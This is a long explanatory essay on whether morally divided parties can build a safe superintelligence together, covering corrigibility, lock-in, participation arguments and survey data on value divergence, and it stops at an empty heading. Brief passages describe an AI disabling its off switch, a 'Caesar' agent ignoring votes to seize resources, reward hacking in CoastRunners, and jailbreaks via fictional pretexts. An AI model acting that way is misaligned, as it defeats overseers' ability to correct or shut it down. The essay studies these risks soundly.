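# Can many parties who disagree about morality develop a safe superintelligence together?

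## What would it mean to develop a superintelligence collectively?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Faced with a new disease, it might work out the mechanism, design a drug and plan the trials before a human team had finished reading the existing research, and it would be as far ahead in law or diplomacy. Nobody has built one, and according to Outlook India's November 2026 explainer *Beyond Human Intelligence*, there is no agreed technical threshold for its arrival. Some people argue that a superintelligence would be safer if very many people helped shape and oversee it. Others object that societies disagree sharply about basic moral questions, so a project with so many participants might never settle on what the system should do.

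The debate about collective development concerns systems far beyond human ability, but politicians have begun to use "superintelligence" more broadly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence permanently, include systems that only "match" human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A White House executive order of 29 September 2026 tells US agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which would include a spam filter.

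Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or values that people mean it to have. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a small, well-known failure in which an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners found that it could score by looping in circles, and never finished the race. People use "alignment" in several senses, and *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three: a system that reliably does its task, a system that does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and a system that does not pursue goals that would lead it to take over from humans. Progress on one can be a setback on another. For example, reducing how often a model invents facts makes it more reliable, but if the model has a hidden aim, this also makes it better at pursuing that aim. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement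 to build an "aligned" system and have different systems in mind.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Suppose the operators of an AI-run power grid find a fault and order the system to stop. A corrigible system stops, even though that means failing at its job. One that isn't corrigible might disable its off switch, since it can't achieve its goals while it is off.

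Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or rulers becomes practically impossible to change. If engineers in 1800 had built a machine that enforced the laws of their day against every later reformer, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. Corrigibility alone does not prevent lock-in, because a machine that accepts every correction from one dictator, and from nobody else, is fully corrigible from his point of view and may keep him in power permanently.

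### The technical problem and the normative problem

Researchers commonly divide alignment into two problems. The technical problem is how to make a system reliably hold any chosen goal, even in situations nobody foresaw. The normative problem is which goal to choose. A perfect solution to the technical problem would make the boat finish the race, but somebody would still have to decide that it should race. If every adult on Earth voted for the same values, engineers would still not know how to build a superintelligence that held them.

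A machine that learns values from people does not avoid the normative problem. Gabriel considers several versions of this idea, in which a system might imitate a moral expert, infer values from records of how large numbers of people behave, or emerge from a simulated contest in which the most moral agents survive. Its developers would still have to decide who counts as an expert, whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths in the data, or what makes one agent more moral than another. The underlying difficulty is the distinction between facts and values: a complete record of what people do and believe does not establish what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken.

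*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) makes a similar point about two methods that developers use on chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In constitutional AI, developers train the model on a written list of principles. Both methods put values into a system, so they belong to the technical problem. The list could be written by a committee of ethicists or by the whole affected public. Similarly, a company can collect a million ratings without letting the public choose the model's values.

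The two problems affect each other, though. Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total reward over time, which is close to the structure of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the greatest happiness. Rights are harder to fit in, because a right forbids certain acts however large the total would be. If Gabriel is correct, the choice of training method favours some parties' morality before anyone has consulted them. He was writing in 2020 about agents much simpler than the language models of 2026, which discuss rights and reasons fluently. The bias may be smaller than he feared, but nobody has shown that it is zero.

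### Four meanings of "collectively"

Collective development means building a system under arrangements that give many parties (people, companies, states or communities) real influence over its values, its oversight or both. At least four quite different arrangements fit that description, and we can compare them by considering a woman with a terminal illness who asks an AI system whether she should seek a doctor's help to die, and how to go about it. The Netherlands permits doctors to give such help under certain conditions, while many other countries prosecute them. Some people think the act is wrong everywhere, and others think it is cruel to refuse.

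In the most familiar sense, developing a superintelligence collectively means training one system on many people's input. Developers ask thousands of people how the system should answer, and train it on the replies. The disagreement is therefore in the data before the woman types anything. Suppose 60% of those consulted want the system to explain her options and 40% want it to urge her against them. Somebody has to decide whether the majority wins, whether the system should blend the two answers, and whether the views of people from her country count for more. The single reply she receives may show no sign of what the 40% wanted.

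A second possibility is that several states or companies jointly control one system, as in proposals for an international project. The members would then have to negotiate their moral disagreements. Suppose one member state permits assisted dying and another imprisons doctors for it. They might agree that the system should follow the law of the user's country. If they instead give each member a veto, the system may be unable to give anyone an answer on the subject. Bargaining power matters here in a way it need not in a survey, because a state that supplies most of the computer chips can insist on more than one that supplies most of the people.

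The superintelligence could also be a network of many AI agents that belong to many people, with abilities that no single agent has. Craig Kaplan, the guest in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, a debate published by Shapira, has a plan of this sort. The woman's own agent answers by her values, which causes no dispute until it has to deal with other people's agents. Hers tries to book a consultation, her brother's asks a court to prevent it, and the clinic's must decide which of them to deal with. The owners don't have to agree about assisted dying, but they do need common rules for what one agent may do to another's plans.

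Finally, many separate systems, with different makers and different values, might check one another. One system explains the woman's options. A rival system, whose makers regard assisted dying as killing, reports that the first is helping to kill a patient. Whoever receives the report must work out whether a system has malfunctioned or the makers hold different moral views. This is awkward because the checks are worth having only if the systems differ enough not to share the same faults.

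The arrangements can be combined, and they give people different kinds of influence. Someone who answers a developer's survey has some influence over the system's values but no power to switch it off, while a state in a joint project may have that power. The makers of rival systems can watch one another without sharing any values.

### The two arguments

The case for participation can be set out as follows.

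- P1. Somebody has to choose what a superintelligence should value, and no technical method makes the choice for them.
- P2. If a few developers and their chosen experts make the choice, their blind spots and interests go into the system.
- P3. Broad participation, meaning input from a large and varied set of people beyond that group, corrects many of these errors. People know their own interests, and many judges together make fewer mistakes than a few.
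- P4. Shared oversight, in which several parties jointly hold the power to inspect, correct or stop the system, makes it harder for one party to seize the system and likelier that somebody notices when it goes wrong.
- P5. Therefore a superintelligence would be safer under collective development than under the control of a small group.

The second half of P3 often rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each voter chooses between two options, one of them correct, and has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With *p* at 0.55, a majority of 1,001 voters is correct more than 99.9% of the time, but with *p* at 0.45 it is wrong just as often. Steingrüber and Baum observe that real voters almost never meet these conditions, although weaker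 versions of the theorem exist. They add that the theorem could also apply to a large panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which is one of the things people dispute about morality.

Steingrüber and Baum also discuss a different reason to involve the public, which is that a few people have no right to impose their values on everyone else, however good those values are. This claim about legitimacy could be true even if P5 were false, and a legitimate project could still end in disaster.

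The objection from disagreement runs like this.

- D1. Parties disagree about basic moral questions, and some of the disagreement is fundamental: it would remain if they agreed on all the facts and reasoned without error.
- D2. A superintelligence cannot avoid acting on these questions, because a refusal to answer also favours one side.
- D3. Aggregation, the combining of many people's judgements or preferences into one ranking, rule or decision, does not turn fundamentally conflicting values into a result that all parties can accept.
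- D4. Parties that reject the system's values will not keep up shared oversight of it. They will obstruct decisions, walk out or build a rival system.
- D5. Therefore shared oversight may never settle on shared values, and collective development cannot be relied on to produce a safe superintelligence.

Surveys provide evidence about the first half of D1, but the second half is harder to test because no one has observed a population that agrees on all the facts. D3 is partly mathematical, and D4 is a prediction about how parties behave.

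Both arguments start from moral disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum hold that it leaves a gap in the justification of any system's values. If reasonable people differ and nobody can prove who is right, a developer cannot defend its choice simply by calling it correct. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to fill that gap. The objector doubts that giving people a say will lead to a decision when they disagree about morality.

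The conclusions are also easier to reconcile than they look, because P5 is a comparison. A collective project might be slow, quarrelsome and unreliable, as D5 claims, and still be safer than one controlled by a single company or general. To refute P5, an objector has to show that disagreement makes the collective project more dangerous than the alternative, for instance because overseers who cannot agree fail to stop a system that a single owner would have stopped.

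### Agreeing on values and agreeing on control

Parties agree on values when they agree about what the system should aim at and how it should act. They agree on control when they agree about who may inspect, correct or stop it, and by what procedure. Either kind of agreement can exist without the other. The two states that will never agree about the dying woman could still agree that nobody may retrain the system without both states' approval, and that it must shut down if either orders it to. Two companies with identical moral views could disagree about which of them may shut the system down.

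The distinction matters most for D4, which infers a breakdown of control from a disagreement about values. That objection is much weaker if parties will jointly guard a system whose values some of them dislike. How much they would have to tolerate depends partly on how ambitious the project is. Gabriel contrasts a minimalist aim, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, with a maximalist aim of finding the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. The minimalist aim requires much less agreement. Even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, according to OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, so alignment may not guarantee control. Control also raises moral questions. Corrigibility means obedience to those *entitled* to give the order, and people will argue on moral grounds about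 whether that entitlement belongs to states, to shareholders or to a majority of humanity.

These questions had become practical by late 2026. The newest frontier models in November included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi thought that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Outlook India is more cautious, reporting that AI systems still make basic errors in long projects and that none has yet developed its own successor without human help, although Anthropic delegates a growing share of its development work to AI agents. The companies largely decide how fast to go. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed training its next model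 by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would place independent evaluators inside the companies and let government block unsafe models, while Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" outright. Both proposals, as reported, are about control, and would leave the company that trained a chatbot largely free to decide what it tells the dying woman.

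## Why might broad participation keep the system on a good track?

Craig Kaplan, a cognitive scientist who founded the technology consultancy iQ Company, wants millions of people to take part in making a superintelligence. He thinks AI companies are building the wrong kind of machine. A large language model stores its knowledge in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so its makers have to test it after training and correct the faults they find. In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, Kaplan (2024) compares this to the arcade game Whack-a-Mole, because users keep finding new ways to get forbidden answers, for instance by claiming to need the details of a bioweapon for a science fiction story.

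Kaplan proposes a network of AI agents that participants would train and customise. The agents would solve problems together under a common set of explicit rules that people can read and audit, though any single agent could be as opaque as a present-day chatbot. He compares this with human society, which regulates what people do, not what they think. He expects superintelligence to come from the combined work of many lesser systems, much as an aircraft company builds planes that no employee could design alone. Participants would teach the network what they know and care about, and each of them, with their agents, would have a vote on the ethics and behaviour of the whole system. The agents would also check one another's work, faster than a human inspector could follow.

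Kaplan concedes that all this determines only the system's starting values, and that his designs do not guarantee those values will stay the same as the system evolves, though they include ways to update the values and police bad agents later. Yet he claims in the same white paper that the system would stay safe no matter how fast it thought, even when people could no longer keep up. Both claims can be true only if the policing works without human help, which requires the policing agents to keep their original values while the rest of the network changes. He does not explain why they would keep them, or what would happen after a 60 to 40 vote on assisted dying, though on the latter he mentions that his company has developed methods for resolving conflicts between values.

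Nobody has tested the design as a route to superintelligence. As a precedent, Kaplan cites a hedge fund that used his company's system for pooling judgements and ranked in the top ten in 2018. Share prices are an easy subject for a crowd because forecasters soon learn who was right, whereas a vote on ethics has no such check. In 2024 he wrote that engineers could have a safe superintelligence "today" by combining existing models, but more than two years later nobody has one. iQ Company has patents on earlier work in collective intelligence and forecasting, but in March 2026 it still listed Kaplan's filings on safe general AI and personalised superintelligence as pending. Even if granted, those patents would show only that the inventions were new, not that they were safe.

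Kaplan has a commercial interest too. According to iQ Company's *Consulting*, the basic designs are free, but the company charges selected organisations for consulting. He also presents the network as the most profitable path, because a company or country that built it two or three years early might extend its lead until it dominated the market. This seems to conflict with shared oversight, since the dominant company or country would also run the machines that count everybody's votes.

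Kaplan's website estimates the probability of doom, roughly the chance that AI wipes out humanity, at 10% or more for current AI with guardrails, at most 1% once millions of people have a personal superintelligence acting for them, and at most 0.01% for a network of superintelligences. Nobody has data that could distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Kaplan told Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, that no one knows the probability and that his own survey data are "bad", since the respondents had chosen to visit the site.

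In their debate, published in November 2026, Shapira attacked Kaplan's belief that an intelligent being becomes more thoughtful as it becomes smarter, an assumption on which the whole plan depends. Shapira said that someone could build a "slaughter bot" that was also much smarter than people. This applies the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Kaplan answered that such a machine would be smart enough to see that killing everybody is not a good purpose, just as people who see a nice flower do not wipe out all the flowers. But people spare flowers because they like them, and a machine might understand why humans object to killing without sharing the objection.

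Shapira and Kaplan also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would want to "grab the stars", and whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" AI bent on conquest. A system might take as much matter and energy as it could without any malice, because they help with nearly every goal. The objection about conquest bears most directly on a network. If 999,999 agents are content and one is not, the majority can outvote it, but a vote does not stop an agent that ignores the result. The others must also be able to notice the conquest early and be willing to spend resources on preventing it. Shapira reports that he and Kaplan did not reach much consensus, and neither could point to an example, since no one has observed a system much smarter than people. Even if Kaplan is wrong about his network, he could still be right that a great many people should take part.

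### Many judges

Much of the optimism about large numbers goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If three independent voters each have a 55% chance of choosing the correct option, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 17%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

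If each of the 101 voters has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. In a society where most people grew up thinking slavery was natural, adding voters to a vote on slavery would have made the wrong answer more certain to win. A developer who relies on the theorem therefore needs some reason to think that people are right more than half the time on the particular question, and for moral questions nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against.

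Independence matters just as much. If the 101 voters belong to five blocs of about equal size, and each bloc votes as its leader does, the vote contains only five separate judgements. When each leader has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 59% of the time. A hundred million voters in five blocs would be right no more often. People take many of their moral views from a parent, a religion or a party, so a global consultation may contain far fewer separate judgements than participants. To get the benefit that Condorcet described, a developer would do better to look for people whose opinions come from different sources than to survey another million whose opinions come from the same ones.

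A small panel of experts may do as well as a large public vote. If five experts judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is correct about 84% of the time. A majority of 101 independent members of the public, each right 55% of the time, does about as well. But the experts might be less independent than the public, because they have read the same books and taught one another's students. We can't use the theorem alone to decide which group is better, because nobody has measured how competent or independent either group is on moral questions.

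Steingrüber and Baum also see a tension in relying on the theorem's assumption of a correct answer. Many people want democratic alignment because they are unsure whether moral questions have correct answers, so it is strange to then praise a vote for finding them. A defender could reply that the vote is a sensible hedge. If there are correct answers and people are better than chance, a large vote helps to find them, and if there are none, the vote has not missed anything. I think this reply removes the contradiction, but the theorem still requires people to be better than chance at answering moral questions. It fits the factual questions behind a moral decision better, such as whether patients will understand a warning.

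One argument for participation is that people need not be good at moral philosophy if they know what is good for themselves, so an AI system shaped by the affected public will treat the public better. Steingrüber and Baum find it plausible that experts have biases that disadvantage some groups, and that members of those groups, if given a say, would not disadvantage themselves. But they want defenders of participation to estimate the risk from expert bias properly and to show that the public process doesn't carry a similar risk. Defenders also have to deal with cases where voters seem to choose against their own interests, such as the paper's examples of Brexit and the climate crisis. It would be easier to show that participation helped people in one case than that it typically does. And even if all voters know their own interests perfectly, a majority vote shows what suits the majority,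 so a minority with different interests might have been better off with a conscientious expert.

### Diverse groups and the search for errors

A group can also gain from members who think differently, even when none of them is especially skilled. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated agents looking for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each agent had three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 10. It checked the values that many places ahead, moved when it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its three steps led to an improvement. In a team, the next agent then started where the last had stopped. On average, a team of ten agents chosen at random scored about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than a team of the ten agents that did best alone. The best agents tended to have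 similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

The same idea applies to finding faults in an AI system. If ten excellent testers each find 60% of the faults, but they trained together and all find the same 60%, the group finds only 60%. Ten weaker testers who each find 20%, independently of one another, together find 1 − 0.8¹⁰ of the faults, or about 89%.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that people have since cited as mathematical proof that diversity beats ability. The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this use of it in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that there is one best kind of agent, and that whenever the search gets stuck on an answer that isn't the best, someone in the population can improve on it. It also lets the pool of candidates grow very large. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the best agent, and ten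 copies do no better than one, while a large random group contains someone who can help whenever the search gets stuck. Thompson argued that the conclusion follows almost trivially from these assumptions and that we can learn nothing from it about real groups of people. She seems right to me about the theorem, because real experts are not copies of one another and a real crowd may contain nobody who can improve on the current answer. Her criticism doesn't affect the tester example. That example depends only on how much the testers' blind spots overlap, which one can check by comparing the faults they find.

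A further limit, which matters more for moral disagreement, is that all of Hong and Page's agents use the same scale. They search differently, but they agree on which of two solutions is better, so each accepts the others' improvements. Two people who disagree about assisted dying don't share such a scale, so they disagree about which changes are improvements. Hong and Page's result therefore supports wide participation in finding where a system breaks rules that everybody accepts. Participation can also help with some moral oversights. A developer who has never met anyone with a stammer may build a voice assistant that hangs up on people who have one, and will probably agree that this is bad as soon as somebody mentions it. Participation does much less when the developer understands the complaint and disagrees with it.

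### Rules that other people chose

The argument from legitimacy does not depend on whether participation makes decisions more accurate. Steingrüber and Baum consider two possible explanations of what is wrong with imposing values on people who had no part in choosing them: illegitimate authority and illegitimate coercion.

A person with authority can give others a reason to act by issuing a command, as a teacher can with pupils, while a person with coercive power can restrict what others are free to do. AI systems mostly raise the issue of coercive power. A self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed, or an assistant that refuses to buy meat, gives its user no orders but limits what they can do. Steingrüber and Baum regard the people who set these constraints as the ones who might be coercing the user, and the AI as their instrument. An abusive husband who restricts his wife's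 bank account coerces her in a similarly indirect way.

Whether the refusal is coercive depends on what alternatives the user has. A vegan supermarket coerces nobody as long as customers can shop elsewhere, but if one AI assistant became the only practical way to buy food, its refusal to buy meat could be coercive. The argument from coercion is therefore weak for one chatbot among dozens and much stronger for a single superintelligence that runs a large part of the economy and that nobody could easily avoid. One remedy that requires no public vote is to ensure that people can always choose between systems with different values. But having several independent superintelligences could create other dangers, especially if their makers were racing one another.

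Even where people have no alternative, the case for democracy also requires that coercion be wrong unless justified, that the democratic process justify it, and that experts be unable to. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with each step. For a start, the argument begins from uncertainty about morality but relies on the moral claim that coercion is wrong. They suggest this could be resolved because we can be surer of some moral claims than of others, and the claim about coercion may be one of the surer ones.

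Experts might also justify their choice by a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means scoring each action by each moral theory, then averaging the scores, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true. For example, suppose the experts think it 70% likely that buying meat is harmless and 30% likely that it is gravely wrong. If the purchase scores +1 on the first view and −10 on the second, its expected score is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. Refusing scores 0 on both views, so under this rule the assistant should refuse. A hungry owner who thinks meat harmless may feel that this calculation doesn't justify the refusal to her, and she can reasonably ask who chose the −10. Defenders of democracy would have to turn that reaction into an argument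 that the rule is wrong or that it offers the wrong kind of justification.

The designers of the democratic process must decide who may vote, whether all votes count equally and what people may say during the deliberation. These are moral decisions that some participants may reject, and a vote on them would need rules too, which Steingrüber and Baum call a bootstrapping problem. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a lowest common denominator, too minimal to regulate an AI system effectively. For example, a rule against helping with mass murder would probably pass everywhere, but it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should buy the meat. If the developers then add rules to make the system usable, they are again imposing values on people who did not accept them.

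Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, at least in some applications. They sketch how the two could divide the work of identifying the considerations that bear on a decision, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public could list the considerations, and experts could add any that were missing or veto some of them. This looks workable for making the list, but people who accept the same considerations often disagree about how to weigh them, and choosing between experts and the public for that step remains as hard as before.

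Legitimacy could make a superintelligence safer, though only indirectly. Parties that lose a decision may be more willing to stay in the project and help guard it if they think the procedure was fair, just as the losers of elections in established democracies usually accept the result. Such acceptance is much less certain when the stakes include the permanent values of a superintelligence.

### How many people should hold power?

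A person can vote or answer a developer's questions and still have very little power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* is about the people who do have power. It starts from the worry that advanced AI could leave power with very few people, through a coup or because automation moves wealth from workers to the owners of capital. The essay tries to estimate how many powerholders would give the best chance of a near-ideal future, assuming they differ from one another about as much as randomly selected living people do.

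The main model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" strongly want to use as much of the universe as possible for what the author regards as the correct values, here filling it with diverse kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the most common type, want a pleasant life for people in the Milky Way and care little about the rest. After a period of very fast AI progress, the powerholders bid for the resources of space. The easygoers push up prices nearby, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant galaxies cheaply.

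If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its possible value. With one bodhisattva and three rivals, that fraction is a quarter, and with no bodhisattvas it is zero. Let *p* be the share of people who are bodhisattvas, *q* the share who are rivals, and *N* the number of powerholders. The chance that the powerholders include nobody of either type is (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. If they include at least one person of either type, the bodhisattvas' expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*). The expected value of the future is therefore *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*].

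Forethought gives an example with one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. A group of 1,000 powerholders probably includes neither, and the expected value is about 9% of the maximum. It rises to 43% with 10,000 powerholders and 50% with 100,000. Adding more people after that doesn't change the expected value, because the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals grow at the same rate.

The author then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero, perhaps by starting a physical process that wrecks the universe. If a fraction *d* of people are destroyers, the term in square brackets becomes (1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N*. Even one destroyer per 100,000 people, which is within the range the author offers as a wild guess, changes the results considerably.

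| Powerholders | Expected value with no destroyers | Expected value with one destroyer per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

At these rates, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000, which gives 41%. Adding a powerholder mainly raises the chance of including a bodhisattva when there are few powerholders, and of including a destroyer when there are many. Forethought gives the destroyer model less weight than the others because it is probably hard for one actor to destroy so much.

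The calculation counts people who can each act alone, so it weighs against some kinds of participation and doesn't apply to others. The middle stage of Kaplan's plan would give millions of people a personal superintelligence, and if each one could do irreparable harm, the model would predict disaster. Shapira's "Caesar" is a similar worry about the machines themselves. But a citizen with one vote in a billion on a jointly controlled system cannot destroy anything by herself, so millions of voters can take part without adding millions of separate risks. Letting many people stop the system, while requiring many to agree before it does anything drastic, would keep most of the benefit of having many participants.

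The rates are the author's guesses. To be a bodhisattva, a person needs a strong commitment to doing good with most of her resources (0.1% to 50% of people), a sound way of reflecting on her values (10% to 50% of those), and the right moral intuitions to start from (1% to 100% of those). Multiplying these estimates gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. The share of rivals also matters. If one person in ten were a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the expected value could never exceed about 0.1%, however many people held power.

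The essay defines "correct" values as the ones its author would endorse on reflection, so a rival could use the same model with the labels exchanged. If the two types are equally common, both would calculate that moving from 1,000 powerholders to 10,000 raises their expected share from 9% to 43%. Parties who disagree completely about what the universe is for can therefore both prefer that power be widely spread, at least if neither knows whose side a small ruling group would be on. This seems to me the most useful result in the essay for people who disagree about morality, because it does not require them to settle who is right.

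The calculation changes if most people have projects that could absorb unlimited resources, but everyone also cares a little about some common good. Forethought writes each person's utility as *x* + *m* × *y*, where *x* is spending on her own project, *y* is everyone's total spending on the common good, and *m* is how much she values a unit spent on the common good relative to one spent on her project. If *N* people have one unit each, keeping it is worth 1 to each person, while pooling all the units for the common good is worth *m* × *N* to each. They gain from pooling only if *N* is at least 1/*m*, so people who value the common good a thousandth as much as their own projects need at least 1,000 participants. They also need an enforceable agreement, since anyone who contributes alone gives up a full unit and gets back a thousandth. Such an agreement is a form of moral trade, in which parties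 with different values each give way on what matters less to them.

The author guesses that *m* lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If so, 1,000 powerholders are enough half the time and a million are always enough. A larger group also makes smaller deals possible, which may get in the way of larger ones. In the essay's example, everyone values national glory 80% as much as copies of themselves, and matter arranged to produce pleasure 11% as much. Ten people from ten countries do best by pooling everything for pleasure, which is worth 1.1 to each, compared with 1 for spending their own share on copies of themselves. The author says that with two people from each country, compatriots will pair off and fund national glory instead, which is worth 1.6 to each. But a deal among all twenty to fund pleasure would be worth 2.2 to each, so they would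 pair off only if that deal were too hard to arrange or enforce.

Forethought also expects diversity to improve how powerholders think about their values. A lone dictator may hear only from flattering people and AIs, whereas equals can safely argue with one another. Most of this benefit comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one, and it disappears if they all listen only to their own admirers. Larger groups add people who hold rare moral views and have the means to develop and defend them. Forethought expects little further gain beyond about 10,000 people, because a group that size probably includes someone who instructs AI systems to examine every known moral view, and that person would find most of the neglected insights.

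From these considerations, the author suggests an optimum between 10,000 and a million powerholders. That is far more people than lead any AI company, but far fewer than the eight billion a superintelligence would affect. Forethought does not offer this range as a target, and the author's best guess is that the true optimum is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of seizing it, and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge. They also assume that twice the resources can always produce twice the moral value, and the case for diversity is probably stronger if that is false.

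The assumption that powerholders differ as much as randomly selected people is least realistic for small groups. Colleagues who seized power from inside an AI laboratory would probably share a background and many opinions, like the voters in Condorcet's blocs, so the model would overestimate their moral diversity.

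## How much do societies disagree about basic moral questions?

Both sides in this debate accept that people disagree about morality, but how much they disagree also matters. If societies disagreed about only a few subjects, a joint project could make special arrangements for those and proceed with the rest. The evidence comes mostly from surveys, online games and anthropologists' field notes.

### Values that have moved apart

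Since 1981, researchers on the World Values Survey have asked people around the world what they believe and care about. They ask, for example, how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, and which qualities children should learn. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds up to 2022. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured the spread of those averages in each round.

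Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 values. They moved furthest on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether obedience is important in children. Between the first round and the last, the spread grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. For example, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child when their country first took part. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Countries generally diverged less on questions that had little to do with individual freedom.

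The overall trend is less alarming than these percentages. Across all 40 values, the average country's distance from the worldwide median grew by about 0.003 per round, or roughly 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale over four decades. The early rounds also included few countries, and one of the paper's comparisons starts with 11 and ends with 52. To check whether newcomers were causing the result, Jackson and Medvedev followed the same 33 countries from the 1990s to the 2010s. Those countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s but did not move significantly further apart after that. The large gaps concern a small group of questions and may have stopped growing.

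Researchers disagree about which societies' values have changed. In *The Great Global Divergence of Values*, published in The Garden of Forking Paths, the political scientist Brian Klaas explains the divergence mainly by rapid change in the West, while average views in Africa and Asia stayed roughly the same. But *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis in which support for individual freedom rose in almost every country, though faster in knowledge economies than in traditional ones. The disagreement matters for a project that lasts decades, because the slower countries may catch up if all are changing in the same direction, but there is no reason to expect the gap to close if some are not changing at all.

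Growing richer does not seem to be enough to make countries' moral views converge. Average income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 by 2020. Over that period, the average rating for whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago draws a similar conclusion, arguing that growth gives people the means to live more fully by the values of their own culture, according to *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* (2026). His study is only partly independent evidence because it again uses the World Values Survey, along with Chinese census records.

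Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries have become more alike. A joint project might therefore have to negotiate with a handful of regional blocs, which would be easier than negotiating with 200 countries that each have their own outlook.

### Choosing whom a car should spare

Most questions in the World Values Survey ask about one value at a time. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked people to choose between values. Its website showed a self-driving car with failed brakes, which would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million of these choices. The researchers varied nine features of the scene, such as the characters' ages, their number, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, to estimate how much each affected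 people's choices.

When asked whom a self-driving car should spare, people worldwide most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In choices between young and old, they spared the young about three times in four. Even such wide agreement does not settle what a car should do. Germany's official ethics commission recommended in 2017 that cars never choose between people by age.

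Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mostly Latin America, plus France and some of its former territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. People in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and strong preferences for sparing women and physically fit people. People in all three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing those who crossed legally.

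The paper makes it hard to tell how far apart the clusters are in practice. It gives the gaps in standardised scores, which measure a cluster's distance from the average country relative to how much countries usually differ. If nearly all countries gave nearly the same answer, a difference of two percentage points could look large on this scale. The clusters do fit patterns found in other research on culture, but a cluster with a "much weaker" preference for humans over pets still prefers humans.

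### What people want from a chatbot

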